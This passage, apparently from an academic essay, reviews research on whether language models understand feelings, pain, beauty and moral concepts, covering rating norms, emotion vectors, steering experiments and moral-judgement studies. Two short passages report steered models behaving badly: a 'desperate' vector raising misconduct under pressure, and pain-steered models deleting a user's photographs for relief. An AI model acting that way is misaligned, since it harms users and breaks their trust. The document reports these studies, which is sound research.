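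Interoception is the scale most directly related to feeling. Xu and colleagues measured how far each model's agreement with humans fell short of humans' agreement with each other, in standard deviations (d). On this scale, d was 0.11 for GPT-4, too small to detect reliably, but 1.84 for GPT-3.5, 3.46 for PaLM and 4.06 for Gemini. So a model without a body can come close to human agreement about which words involve inner sensation, although three of the four didn't. The human benchmark came from only 105 pairs of raters who had rated enough of the same words, so GPT-4 may still have been slightly worse than people.

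Training on images probably doesn't explain GPT-4's success. GPT-4 and Gemini were both trained on images, and their advantage over the older text-only models was largest on scales connected with vision. But Gemini's ratings for interoception were the furthest from people's. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4 had learned more from text.

### Is pleasantness a bodily matter?

The study's title suggests that models without bodies miss the bodily part of concepts. Whether this counts against their grasp of feeling depends on whether valence and arousal belong to that part. Xu and colleagues classed both as non-sensorimotor because the rating questions don't mention a particular sense or movement. They say this doesn't mean the scales are unrelated to the body, and acknowledge that emotion and interoception are closely related.

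If Damasio is right that feelings register how well the body is doing, valence is more bodily than the use of one's feet. In that case, the models did best on the bodily scale that matters most for evaluative concepts, and much of their failure was on things like torso movements, which have little to do with concepts such as cruelty. Someone who thinks a body is necessary can correctly reply that rating a word's valence doesn't require knowing how pleasantness feels, since Turney and Littman's program did it by counting neighbouring words. But this reply concedes that a system can judge valence without feeling anything.

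The result for arousal is less secure. When Xu and colleagues used a different set of human ratings, GPT-4's correlation for arousal fell from 0.64 to 0.43 and Gemini's from 0.66 to 0.15. Both models' correlations for valence stayed above 0.8. The two sets of human ratings also agreed less on arousal than on valence, so the human data may explain some of the drop.

The poor results for movement may also partly reflect disagreement among the raters. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), people rated 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, because a furry bat and a wooden bat involve different sensations. Individual raters' correlations with everyone else's average were around 0.64 for the senses but just under 0.5 for movement. Noisy ratings are harder for any model to match. Xu's d values, which allow for disagreement among people, fit this explanation, since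 by that measure GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini generally fell further short on the senses than on movement. GPT-4's correlations with Trott and Bergen's ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.75, and in some cases its ratings were closer to the human average than individual people's were.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take Xu's results as evidence that human concepts draw on the senses as well as on language. They also ask how much sensory information language already contains, and whether taste and smell contribute much to most concepts. If they don't, a model's mistakes about smell are weak evidence of whether it has learned the concept.

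### Poems and rabies

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, had four OpenAI models rate 3,611 of the Lancaster words on the six senses. On interoception, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.725 with the human averages. When the researchers repeatedly split the human ratings into two groups of ten raters, the groups' averages correlated at 0.707, so GPT-4o matched people about as well as they matched each other. GPT-4 scored 0.660, and the two smaller models 0.549. These overall correlations don't show which words the models and people rated differently.

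By one of the researchers' measures, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both far from the human ratings of inner sensation for only 32 words. They rated 23 of these too high and nine too low. They tended to give high ratings to words for things that stir emotions, such as "burden", "majesty" and "poem", which people rated low. They rated diseases such as "leukemia", "psychosis" and "rabies" lower than people did.

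Lee and colleagues suggest that people rated the diseases by imagining pain or fear, while the models relied on definitions. A definition of leukemia mentions blood cells but may not mention exhaustion. People who think concepts require a body would expect this kind of mistake. It could matter in practice, because a model that treats an illness mainly as a diagnosis might underestimate how cruel it is to neglect the patient. But few if any of the raters can have had rabies, which is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, so they must also have relied on what they had heard, perhaps helped by memories of their own fevers and fear.

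The high rating for "poem" is harder to call a mistake, since some poems give people a lump in the throat. Other high ratings seem to come from loose association. For instance, the models rated "clothier" high for touch, apparently because clothiers handle fabric, although people don't usually recognise a clothier by touch.

### Training a model on people's ratings

If a model's ratings differ from people's, developers can fine-tune it, or train it further, on human ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation between the model's similarity matrix and the human one rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

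The improvement carried over between languages. Training on English ratings raised the score for Dutch words from 0.125 to 0.641, and training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words from 0.192 to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet training on them also raised the model's score for movement in English from 0.105 to 0.345. But training on 800 multiple-choice questions about sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells barely improved the model's ratings.

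The training may have helped GPT-4o-mini express knowledge it already had, or it may have taught the model to imitate people who fill in rating scales. Simple copying can't explain the gains, because the test words weren't in the training set. The model learned to rate "shouter" high for hearing and for the mouth, so it must already have had information that distinguishes a shouter from, say, a sitter. The gains in the other language also suggest that it had relevant knowledge before the training. The failure of the multiple-choice training fits imitation better, since a model that had gained a general grasp of the senses should have been able to use it on a different kind of question.

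Wu and colleagues argue that training reorganised the model's representations. Their main evidence is that the model rated different words most accurately after training than before. However, they didn't measure its internal activity, and a change in how it turned knowledge into ratings could have had the same effect.

Lee's results give another reason to suspect that the untrained model had learned more than its score reflects. Lee and colleagues had tested the same version of GPT-4o-mini with the full instructions for human raters and averaged ten answers for each word. The model's vision ratings correlated with people's at 0.33. Wu and colleagues used a short prompt and got −0.08. The two groups used different words, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the way of asking probably accounts for some of the gap. The most plausible account combines the two readings, with the model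 having learned much of the information from text and training having then taught it to report that information as human raters do.

A study of Chinese words shows more directly that text contains the information. For *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected new ratings from Mandarin speakers. They then took word vectors from a program trained only on Chinese web pages and news, and fitted a simple equation to predict a word's ratings from its vector. They tested the equation on words they hadn't used to fit it. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision, and the similarity matrices correlated at 0.54. People rated "longing" 4.15 on average for inner sensation, and the equation predicted 3.61.

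Fitting the equation and training GPT-4o-mini both still required ratings from people. But the language position allows a model to learn about feelings from people who have them.

### Had the models seen the answers?

The Glasgow and Lancaster Norms are on the internet, so a model's training data may include the ratings that researchers ask it to predict. If the model memorised them, a high score would be very little evidence that it can work them out.

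Language models are unlikely to have memorised the Lancaster ratings wholesale. The norms give all eleven ratings for each word, so a model that had memorised them should have done about as well on movement as on inner sensation, and GPT-4o-mini shouldn't have scored near zero on vision. Memorisation is harder to rule out for valence, because psychologists have published many lists of valence ratings. But the old counting program also did well on valence, with no list except its fourteen seed words.

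Chen and colleagues chose simple word vectors partly to avoid the problem. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, avoided it by using invented words such as "caeduseousness". They trained a network to predict Lancaster ratings from vectors produced by BERT, an older language model, then applied it to the invented words. They also asked 281 students which invented words seemed most related to each sense or movement. The network's predictions matched the students' choices best for inner sensation, with a correlation of 0.73, while five of the eleven scales showed no significant match.

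Nobody had published ratings of "caeduseousness", so the network can't have memorized them, but spelling might explain the match. English nouns that end in "-ness" or "-tion" often name inner states, such as "sadness" and "frustration", and Gupta and colleagues found that words containing "tion" were among those students tended to choose for inner sensation. The experiment therefore shows that the network had learned a pattern that readers also know, which is much less than understanding a feeling.

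### Tests of emotional intelligence

Rating single words is very different from understanding why a colleague is upset. Psychologists test that kind of understanding with short scenes and multiple-choice answers. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and you choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job bursts into tears ten minutes before your meeting, and you choose among five things to do.

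Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. Two of the tests are about identifying what someone in a story feels or, in a few cases, what caused the feeling. The other three are about how to handle one's own emotions or somebody else's.

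The scores are good evidence that models can use emotion concepts to explain and predict, at least in situations like these, but they don't show that models understand emotions better than people do. Most of the tests are scored against psychological theories. The test with the crying colleague, for example, uses a theory of when to accommodate, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid. A model has probably read a lot about such theories, while a person who has often skipped meetings to comfort people may lose marks. In addition, many of the people in the comparison were students.

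The models may also have seen some of these items, since the publishers put full lists online for at least three of the tests. Schlegel and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT-4 write new scenes with new answers, and gave both versions to a total of 467 people. The new tests were about as hard as the old ones, and people's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. ChatGPT-4 couldn't have written the new tests from memorised answers alone, but it had just worked through the originals and been given the correct answers to the items it got wrong, so it had good examples to imitate.

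### Thinking of a feeling without being asked

In all these tests, the prompts name feelings or sensations as the subject. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) examined how 21 models, including the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respond when the prompt mentions neither.

In an earlier German study, people wrote down whatever came to mind when they read abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues began by giving language models 293 of these words in English and asking for four properties, situations or associations for each. They sorted the answers into sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and verbal association, then checked whether the models used each category for the same words as people did. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, whereas the researchers estimated that two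 groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. For "betrayal", for example, a person might write "feeling sick" and a model "trust".

The difference between German and English could have lowered the models' scores, but a second comparison, based on an English-language study, gave almost the same result. The best models reached 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

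When the researchers prompted the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion and morality, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on this task. The models could therefore rate fairly accurately how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked, but they often left emotion out otherwise.

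Training models to be good assistants might explain this. Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *The Zero Body Problem*, compared short stories by people and 19 models. Google's Gemini models scored higher than people on most scales of sensory language, while most of the models from four other families scored lower. None of the models had a body, so the lack of one can't explain why some used more sensory language than people and others used less. Hicke and colleagues suspect that preference training discourages sensory language. In a set of human preferences published by Anthropic, the responses people rejected contained more language about sight and touch than those they chose. But the chosen responses contained slightly more language about inner sensation, so preferences like these wouldn't teach a model to leave out feelings.

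Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that larger models or better training on text will close the gap between models' lists of associations and people's. They didn't try training a model on people's lists, though, and Wu and colleagues closed much of the gap in ratings with a few thousand words. It also isn't clear how much a list of four associations reveals about a model's judgement in a real case. If models do tend to overlook feelings that nobody mentions, they could make serious mistakes about cruelty. A model might rate loneliness accurately when asked, yet write a care-home timetable that leaves a widower eating every meal alone.

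## Emotion concepts inside language models

If a model plans a timetable that leaves a widower eating alone, it may have no representation of his loneliness, or it may have one and fail to use it. Researchers can't tell which from its answers. They can learn more by recording the network's internal activity while it processes a story, then altering that activity to see what changes.

### How to find a direction for fear

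A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates every token's list of numbers with information from the surrounding tokens. A hypothetical tiny model might have only two numbers in each list. Researchers would average these lists over many stories about each of three emotions, then subtract the average for all three, (5, 3), from each emotion's average.

| Emotion in the stories | Average activity | After subtracting (5, 3) |
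|---|---|---|
| Joy | (9, 4) | (4, 1) |
| Fear | (3, 5) | (−2, 2) |
| Sadness | (3, 0) | (−2, −3) |

The overall average reflects what all the stories have in common, such as being short and in English. Subtracting it leaves an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Here the first number separates joy from the two unpleasant emotions, and the second separates fear from sadness, which is less agitated.

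Researchers can then measure how far the activity for a new passage points along each vector. Suppose a passage about a noise downstairs at night produces (2, 4), or (−3, 1) after subtracting the average. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives (−3 × −2) + (1 × 2) = 8 for fear. The same calculation gives 3 for sadness and −11 for joy.

A high score doesn't show that the vector affects what the model does. A barometer also falls before a storm without causing it. Researchers test for an effect by steering the model, which means adding the fear vector to the activity for a neutral sentence, turning (5, 3) into (3, 5), and looking at what the model writes next. If its output changes in ways that suit fear, and random vectors of the same size don't have that effect, the fear vector helps to cause the output.

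### An overdose and a list of chores

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models at the time. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics and told it not to use the emotion word or direct synonyms. They then averaged the model's activity over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed the main directions in which activity varied across emotionally neutral text.

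In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says they have taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activity increased along the "afraid" vector and decreased along the "calm" vector. In another version, the user says they feel great and the pain has gone, and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose.

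This is an especially good test because the user was cheerful about something dangerous. The vector followed the danger rather than the user's mood, as a friend's alarm would. Applying an evaluative concept often requires noticing facts that the words don't label as good or bad. People write a lot about overdoses, though, so this was a fairly easy case.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity. An activity's score rises when it is chosen over another, especially a high-scoring one. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to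 score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

Steering the model with these vectors changed its preferences, so the link was more than a correlation. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity, the activity's score rose by 212 points on average. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose an activity over one it had previously ranked as equal about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% of the time after the second. Across 35 vectors, those that best predicted the model's preferences also shifted them most (r = 0.85).

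The researchers steered only the words for the activity, so the model may have picked "format data into tables" because it processed the phrase as a description of something blissful. The vector need not have put the model in a good mood. On that reading, the model still used the concept of bliss to decide which activity was better.

In tests that put the model under pressure, steering with the "desperate" vector made misconduct more common, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the text, and steering with the "calm" vector made it less common.

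### Could word vectors do the same?

The study's best-known result is that the model's 171 emotion vectors are arranged largely along valence and arousal, the two dimensions psychologists use to describe affect. The vectors' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second, the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The ratings covered 45 of the emotions.

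Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this particularly surprising and suggested that simple word vectors might show a similar pattern. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested whether such vectors could also identify emotions in stories. He used fixed vectors, which give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs, and represented each story by the average of its word vectors, ignoring word order. The 709 stories covered twelve emotions without naming them, as the original instructions required. Given a story about fear and one about another emotion, a score based on these vectors picked out the fear story roughly 84 to 88% of the time. Fixed vectors were about as good at separating sentences about pain from similar sentences on other subjects.

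A story about grief contains funerals and empty chairs even if nobody mentions grief, so a program can identify the emotion from vocabulary alone. Detecting an emotion in a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred what a character feels. But averaging word vectors can't explain the overdose result, because changing "1,000" to "8,000" shifts the average in the same direction whether the sentence is about milligrams of Tylenol or steps on a walk. Barenholtz notes that fixed word vectors also can't explain how steering changes behaviour.

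Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, measured how much of the pattern exists before a model does any processing. In six versions of Google's Gemma 2, emotion vectors built only from the fixed vectors the models start with for each token correlated with human valence ratings at about 0.5, and hardly at all with arousal ratings. Two-thirds of the way through the networks, the correlations were 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. So Sofroniew and colleagues were partly right about word vectors, but the layers strengthen the link with valence and supply most of the link with arousal.

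### The same pattern in other models

Anthropic trains Claude to act as a helpful assistant, and that training could have produced the vectors. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested this on the largest Gemma 2 model before its developers had trained it as an assistant. The correlation with valence was 0.72, so a model can learn this structure just by predicting text. Even in documents that contained a vector's own word, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time, so the vectors weren't simply detecting emotion words. However, at least half of the vectors were most active on tokens with no conceptual content, so where a vector peaks can be a poor guide to what it represents.

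Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, with stories written by each. The table gives correlations with human ratings, with ranges covering different versions of a model or sets of stories.

| Model and where researchers measured it | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two-thirds of the way through | 0.81 | 0.66 |
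| Gemma 2, two-thirds of the way through | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.67 |
| Gemma 2, starting word vectors only | 0.48–0.51 | 0.12–0.18 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, best layer | 0.79–0.83 | 0.21–0.41 |
| Apertus 8B, best layer | 0.72–0.76 | 0.17–0.45 |

The two smaller models had similar results, but the main component matched valence at different layers. In Apertus, it was almost unrelated to valence until halfway through the network, then quickly came to match it. In Gemma 4, the match was best before the halfway point and then largely disappeared, although the emotions kept roughly the same arrangement relative to one another. A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore miss the pattern in one model and find it in the other.

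In Gemma 2, model size made little difference to the correlation with valence. Training the models to follow instructions raised that correlation slightly and lowered the correlation with arousal slightly, both by less than the thresholds Hollowell had set in advance. In Claude, however, the later training made the "brooding" and "reflective" vectors more active before a reply, and the "playful" and "exuberant" vectors less active. Training a model as an assistant may therefore affect when it uses emotion concepts more than it affects how those concepts relate to each other.

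All these studies used stories written by language models, which may portray emotions more tidily than people do. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had written and labelled. They treated two emotions as far apart if a simple classifier could easily distinguish them using the model's activity. The resulting maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B. But Choi and Weber included only comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, so the maps show only how the models represent emotions they recognise.

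Arousal is consistently harder to recover than valence. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with human ratings of 44,728 single words and found correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Someone who thinks feeling requires a body could attribute this gap to the absence from text of bodily sensations such as a pounding heart. That may be part of the explanation, but van der Ben's group found that using Gemma's stories instead of Apertus's roughly doubled the correlation with arousal in both models, so some text evidently contains much better clues to arousal than other text. Single words contain few, since "running" could describe a jogger or someone fleeing a fire.

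Sun and colleagues also steered models along the two dimensions. Adding or subtracting valence changed the pleasantness of the generated text by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, as scored by a separate program. Lowering arousal made the models refuse more requests, and raising it made them refuse fewer. The researchers suggest this happens because refusals depend on words like "sorry" and "can't", which occupy their own region of the valence–arousal plane, so steering may simply make those words more or less likely.

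That is a good reason not to describe a steered model as agitated or relaxed. It applies less well to Claude's preferences, because Claude answered with the letter A or B. Neither letter is more pleasant than the other, so the "blissful" vector must have affected how the model compared the activities.

### From stories to faces

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emotion vectors capture more than how people write about emotions. If they don't, a vector from stories should be of little use for interpreting a photograph. The study used three models that process both text and images, and extracted vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces, and artificial portraits and scenes.

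Text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. But steering a model by adding a story vector while it processed a face made it more likely to name the matching emotion, much as adding an image vector did. In one model, steering changed the emotion named for 47% of the faces in one collection but the gender named for only 2%, so it hadn't simply disrupted the model's processing of the whole image. Removing the directions spanned by the six vectors also impaired emotion recognition much more than removing the same number of random directions.

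A model's concept of fear can therefore connect a story about a burglar with a photograph of wide eyes, which is the flexible use we would expect from someone who has the concept. But the models had trained on images as well as text, so the result doesn't show that words alone could teach them what a frightened face looks like. In one collection of face photographs, the vectors for disgust were oddly closer to those for happiness than to those for anger, which suggests that, along with the emotions, the models learn the habits of whoever assembled and labelled the pictures.

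### A match with the brain

Comparing a model with human brains avoids relying on how people rate or label their feelings. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, used 2,180 short videos of things such as cute animals, car crashes and sporting victories. They repeatedly gave a model three videos and asked which one evoked a different emotional response from the other two. They used its 7.1 million answers to place each video in a 30-dimensional space. They then checked whether videos far apart in this space also produced different patterns of brain activity in five people who watched them in a scanner.

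The model that processed the videos matched the brain activity better than a text-only model given written descriptions. It also did better than spaces based on people's own ratings of how the videos made them feel. Du and colleagues conclude that sensory grounding is essential for a representation of emotion that resembles the brain's.

Their comparison can't support that conclusion. The two models differed in developer and size, and one received the videos while the other received captions. The people in the scanner had also watched the videos. Part of the video model's advantage was in brain areas for vision, where access to the pictures might help even if a model represented emotion poorly. No humans did the odd-one-out task. The researchers simulated human answers from a separate group's averaged ratings, so the model may have beaten only a crude summary of human feeling.

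Even a fair comparison would have tested only vision. Neither model received anything like signals from a heart or gut, so the better match shows that a model can resemble a feeling brain more closely without those signals.

### Taking emotion knowledge away

In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) removed part of what a model had learned, the opposite of a steering experiment, and tested whether it could still recognise emotions. The model was RoBERTa, an older one trained only on text, by filling in missing words. It had to classify whether a Reddit comment expressed each of 27 emotions, such as gratitude, remorse or grief.

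People rated the 27 emotions on 14 attributes. These included valence and arousal, how much each emotion resembled six standard facial expressions, and what kind of situation usually causes it. The researchers then looked for units in the network whose activity tracked these ratings. A unit would match valence, for example, if its activity was similar for gratitude and joy but very different for grief. For each attribute, they set the 4,000 best-matching units out of 36,864 to zero. The model then made more mistakes than when they zeroed 4,000 random units.

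This is good evidence that the model used information it had learned about emotions to recognise them. If the valence units had only reflected the difference between happy and sad comments, removing them should have done no more damage than removing random ones. Twelve of the 14 attributes contributed in this way. Those that mattered more to people when they judged which emotions were similar also tended to contribute more to the model's recognition of emotions, with an average correlation of 0.47.

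One exception was resemblance to a disgusted face. It affected people's judgements of similarity, but removing the matching units did no special harm to the model. This might be expected if disgust is especially bodily. However, the other five facial expressions did contribute, even though RoBERTa had never seen a face. People can also usually tell that a Reddit comment expresses disgust without picturing the writer's expression.

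Li and colleagues say that their results can't show whether feelings themselves depend on language. But the experiment does show that a system can learn enough about emotion from text to recognise it in comments it hasn't seen before, and that it draws on knowledge similar to people's. Together with the steering experiments, this makes it hard to argue that models only copy emotion words that usually go together.

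### Using the concept of pain without being in pain

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't show whether Claude feels anything. The same method could presumably extract a vector for hunger, but that wouldn't show that the model was hungry. The emotion vectors also aren't specific to the model's own character. Much the same vectors become active for a frightened user, a frightened character in a novel and a reply from the assistant. If a text says that one friend is calm and another is anxious, then refers to one of them as "her", the vector for that friend's emotion becomes active again. This is a good way to keep track of who feels what, but it would be strange if the model became anxious each time the text mentioned the anxious friend.

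Human feelings also tend to last. A woman who has just had terrible news stays sad while she reads a cheerful advert, but Claude's emotion vectors mostly reflect whatever matters for the next few words. The researchers searched for a more lasting state by training a classifier on conversations in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 much more often than chance. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations. A lasting state could still exist in a form that the classifier missed. A language model can also use information from earlier tokens each time it generates a new one, so it may be able to act consistently sad without staying in any one state.

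Anthropic uses the phrase "functional emotions" for the way these representations shape a model's behaviour. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this with saying that a laptop has memory, which nobody takes to mean that the laptop reminisces. It suggests that a different word would cause less confusion, but says better ones are hard to find.

Adding a vector for pain may be the closest researchers can come to giving a model Mary's accident with the door. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which models steered with such vectors choose between a button that offers relief but does damage, such as deleting the user's photographs, and a harmless alternative. One model deleted the photographs in about 80% of trials with the pain vector, compared with 29% with a sadness vector. But the order of the options also had a large effect. In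 one set of trials, the model deleted the photographs 92% of the time when the relief button came first and 16% of the time when it came second. A person in agony would presumably seek relief regardless of the order, so the deletions may not show that the model was trying to stop its pain.

The steered models also didn't report being in pain. This is a weak reason to doubt that they were. People in severe pain usually say so, but a model might have a state that it can't describe.

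## Moral and aesthetic judgement in language models

Recognising that a character is frightened is different from judging whether an unfamiliar act is cruel. McDowell's followers expect a system without feelings to fail at the second task, because they think cruel acts share no pattern that an outsider could use to identify new ones. Beauty is at least as hard to define as cruelty, so the same claim can be tested by having a model judge the beauty of photographs.

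### Rating 347 photographs

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared how people and three leading models of mid-2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) responded to everyday photographs. The human responses came from *Bodily sensations, emotions, and personality traits in the aesthetic experience* (Washizu, Abe and colleagues, 2025), in which 511 people in Japan each viewed 18 photographs from a set of 347, mostly taken by amateurs. For each photograph, participants clicked on an outline of a body to show where they felt a reaction. They then rated the photograph from 1 to 9 for beauty, valence and arousal, and picked the three emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 32. The models answered similar questions in Japanese and English.

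If people's average beauty rating was one point higher for one photograph than for another, the models' average rating tended to be 0.97 points higher. The models also gave higher ratings than people overall, by roughly 1.3 to 1.4 points. For models and people alike, the best predictors of a beauty rating were how much an earlier group of raters had liked the photograph's content and how willing they were to share it. Composition, light and colour were weaker predictors.

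The models are unlikely to have memorised the ratings, since Washizu and colleagues published their paper after all three models had come out. Their training data may have included the earlier group's scores, which are in the same public collection as the photographs. People also post many snapshots online, so the study tested the models on new examples of a familiar kind of picture. McDowell's outsider might judge those correctly.

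Most emotions had the same relation to beauty in models and people. Photographs that scored high for joy or satisfaction also scored high for beauty, and those that scored high for disgust scored low. But awe was associated with beauty in the models and not in people. Abe and colleagues suggest that the models follow books on aesthetics, which often connect awe and beauty, while people associate awe partly with fear. If so, the models had learned what people write about beauty in general, which isn't quite what people feel when they look at a snapshot.

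People and models differed most in which parts of the body they linked to beauty. When people found a photograph more beautiful, a larger share of their clicks fell on the upper abdomen, and no other region showed a significant link. Most model conditions didn't show this pattern. Instead, beauty tended to go with lower scores for the hands and feet.

### Does the bodily mismatch matter?

Abe and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people perceive their inner sensations imprecisely and describe them inconsistently, so text contains too little for a model to learn from. The other is that developers may have accidentally caused the mismatch when they trained the models to behave well. For example, principles that Anthropic published in 2023 for training Claude favour responses that don't imply the model has a body. The second explanation seems weaker because it could more easily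 account for a model that reports little sensation anywhere than for one that reports it in the wrong places.

The models may also have answered a different question than people did. People showed where they felt a reaction, but the researchers asked the models which body parts they associated with the image. A model could associate a photograph of a footballer with feet even if the photograph caused no feeling in anyone. The models also had to choose from seven body parts, which included the upper abdomen but not the chest. Washizu and colleagues sometimes call this region the chest, and note that it contains the heart and lungs. A model that took "upper abdomen" to mean the stomach would not have chosen it for a faster heartbeat. Abe and colleagues accept that the difference in method may have affected the results.

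Even if the mismatch is real, the models' average ratings still followed people's. The models seem to reproduce by other means most of what the sensation contributes to people's judgements of snapshots, though it may not contribute much. Washizu and colleagues found that people who were more aware of their inner sensations reported more of them while looking at the photographs, but didn't rate the photographs as more beautiful. Finding something beautiful could cause the sensation, rather than the other way round.

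The mismatch matters more for explanation. A model that predicts people will like a picture of a lake, but not that the picture may make them catch their breath, understands their reaction less well than they do. It could also mispredict their verdict when the sensation conflicts with what is visible, as when a photograph of a pretty view from a cliff edge makes the viewer's stomach lurch. The researchers didn't pick out such photographs, so the study can't show whether the models would have misjudged them.

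### Matching an average and matching a person

The models' ratings differed less from an individual's than two individuals' ratings differed from each other. As with the word ratings, a model can do this just by staying close to the average. If three people rate a photograph of a concrete car park 2, 5 and 8, and a model rates it 6, the model differs from the people by about 2.3 points on average, while they differ from each other by 4.

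| Comparison | Differences | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 3, 3, 6 | 4 |
| People with the model's rating of 6 | 4, 1, 2 | 2.3 |
| People with their own average of 5 | 3, 0, 3 | 2 |

The model matches an individual's ratings better than other people do, although it has no information about individual tastes, such as who likes concrete. Abe and colleagues found the same order, with the human average closest to individuals' ratings, the models next, and other individuals furthest away. They gave the models no information about the people whose ratings they compared, so the study leaves open whether a model could learn one person's taste.

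A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's even when the model makes serious mistakes about unusual cases. Suppose people rate 50 acts at +3 and 50 at −3. A model gives the same ratings to 96 of them but the opposite ratings to the other four, two from each group. The correlation is still 0.92, even if the model has rated two acts of torture as admirable.

Real comparisons have similar problems. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes work by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, who compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. One model used nine different scores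 and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 values. This last comparison is a little unfair, because averaging many people's answers produces more distinct values than one respondent would give.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found a similar exaggeration in decisions about whom a driverless car should spare. The moral machine experiment measured preferences on a scale from 0, where a feature makes no difference, to 1, where it always decides the outcome. People's preference for saving humans over animals was 0.6, which is equivalent to choosing the humans 80% of the time and the animals 20%. The preference in GPT-4 models was above 0.9. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 1, so it could agree with most people in every case and still misrepresent how divided they are.

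### When one word changes the case

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model was relying on familiar wording. They changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed greatly. Then 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The table shows some average ratings before and after the change.

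| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats becomes rats | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
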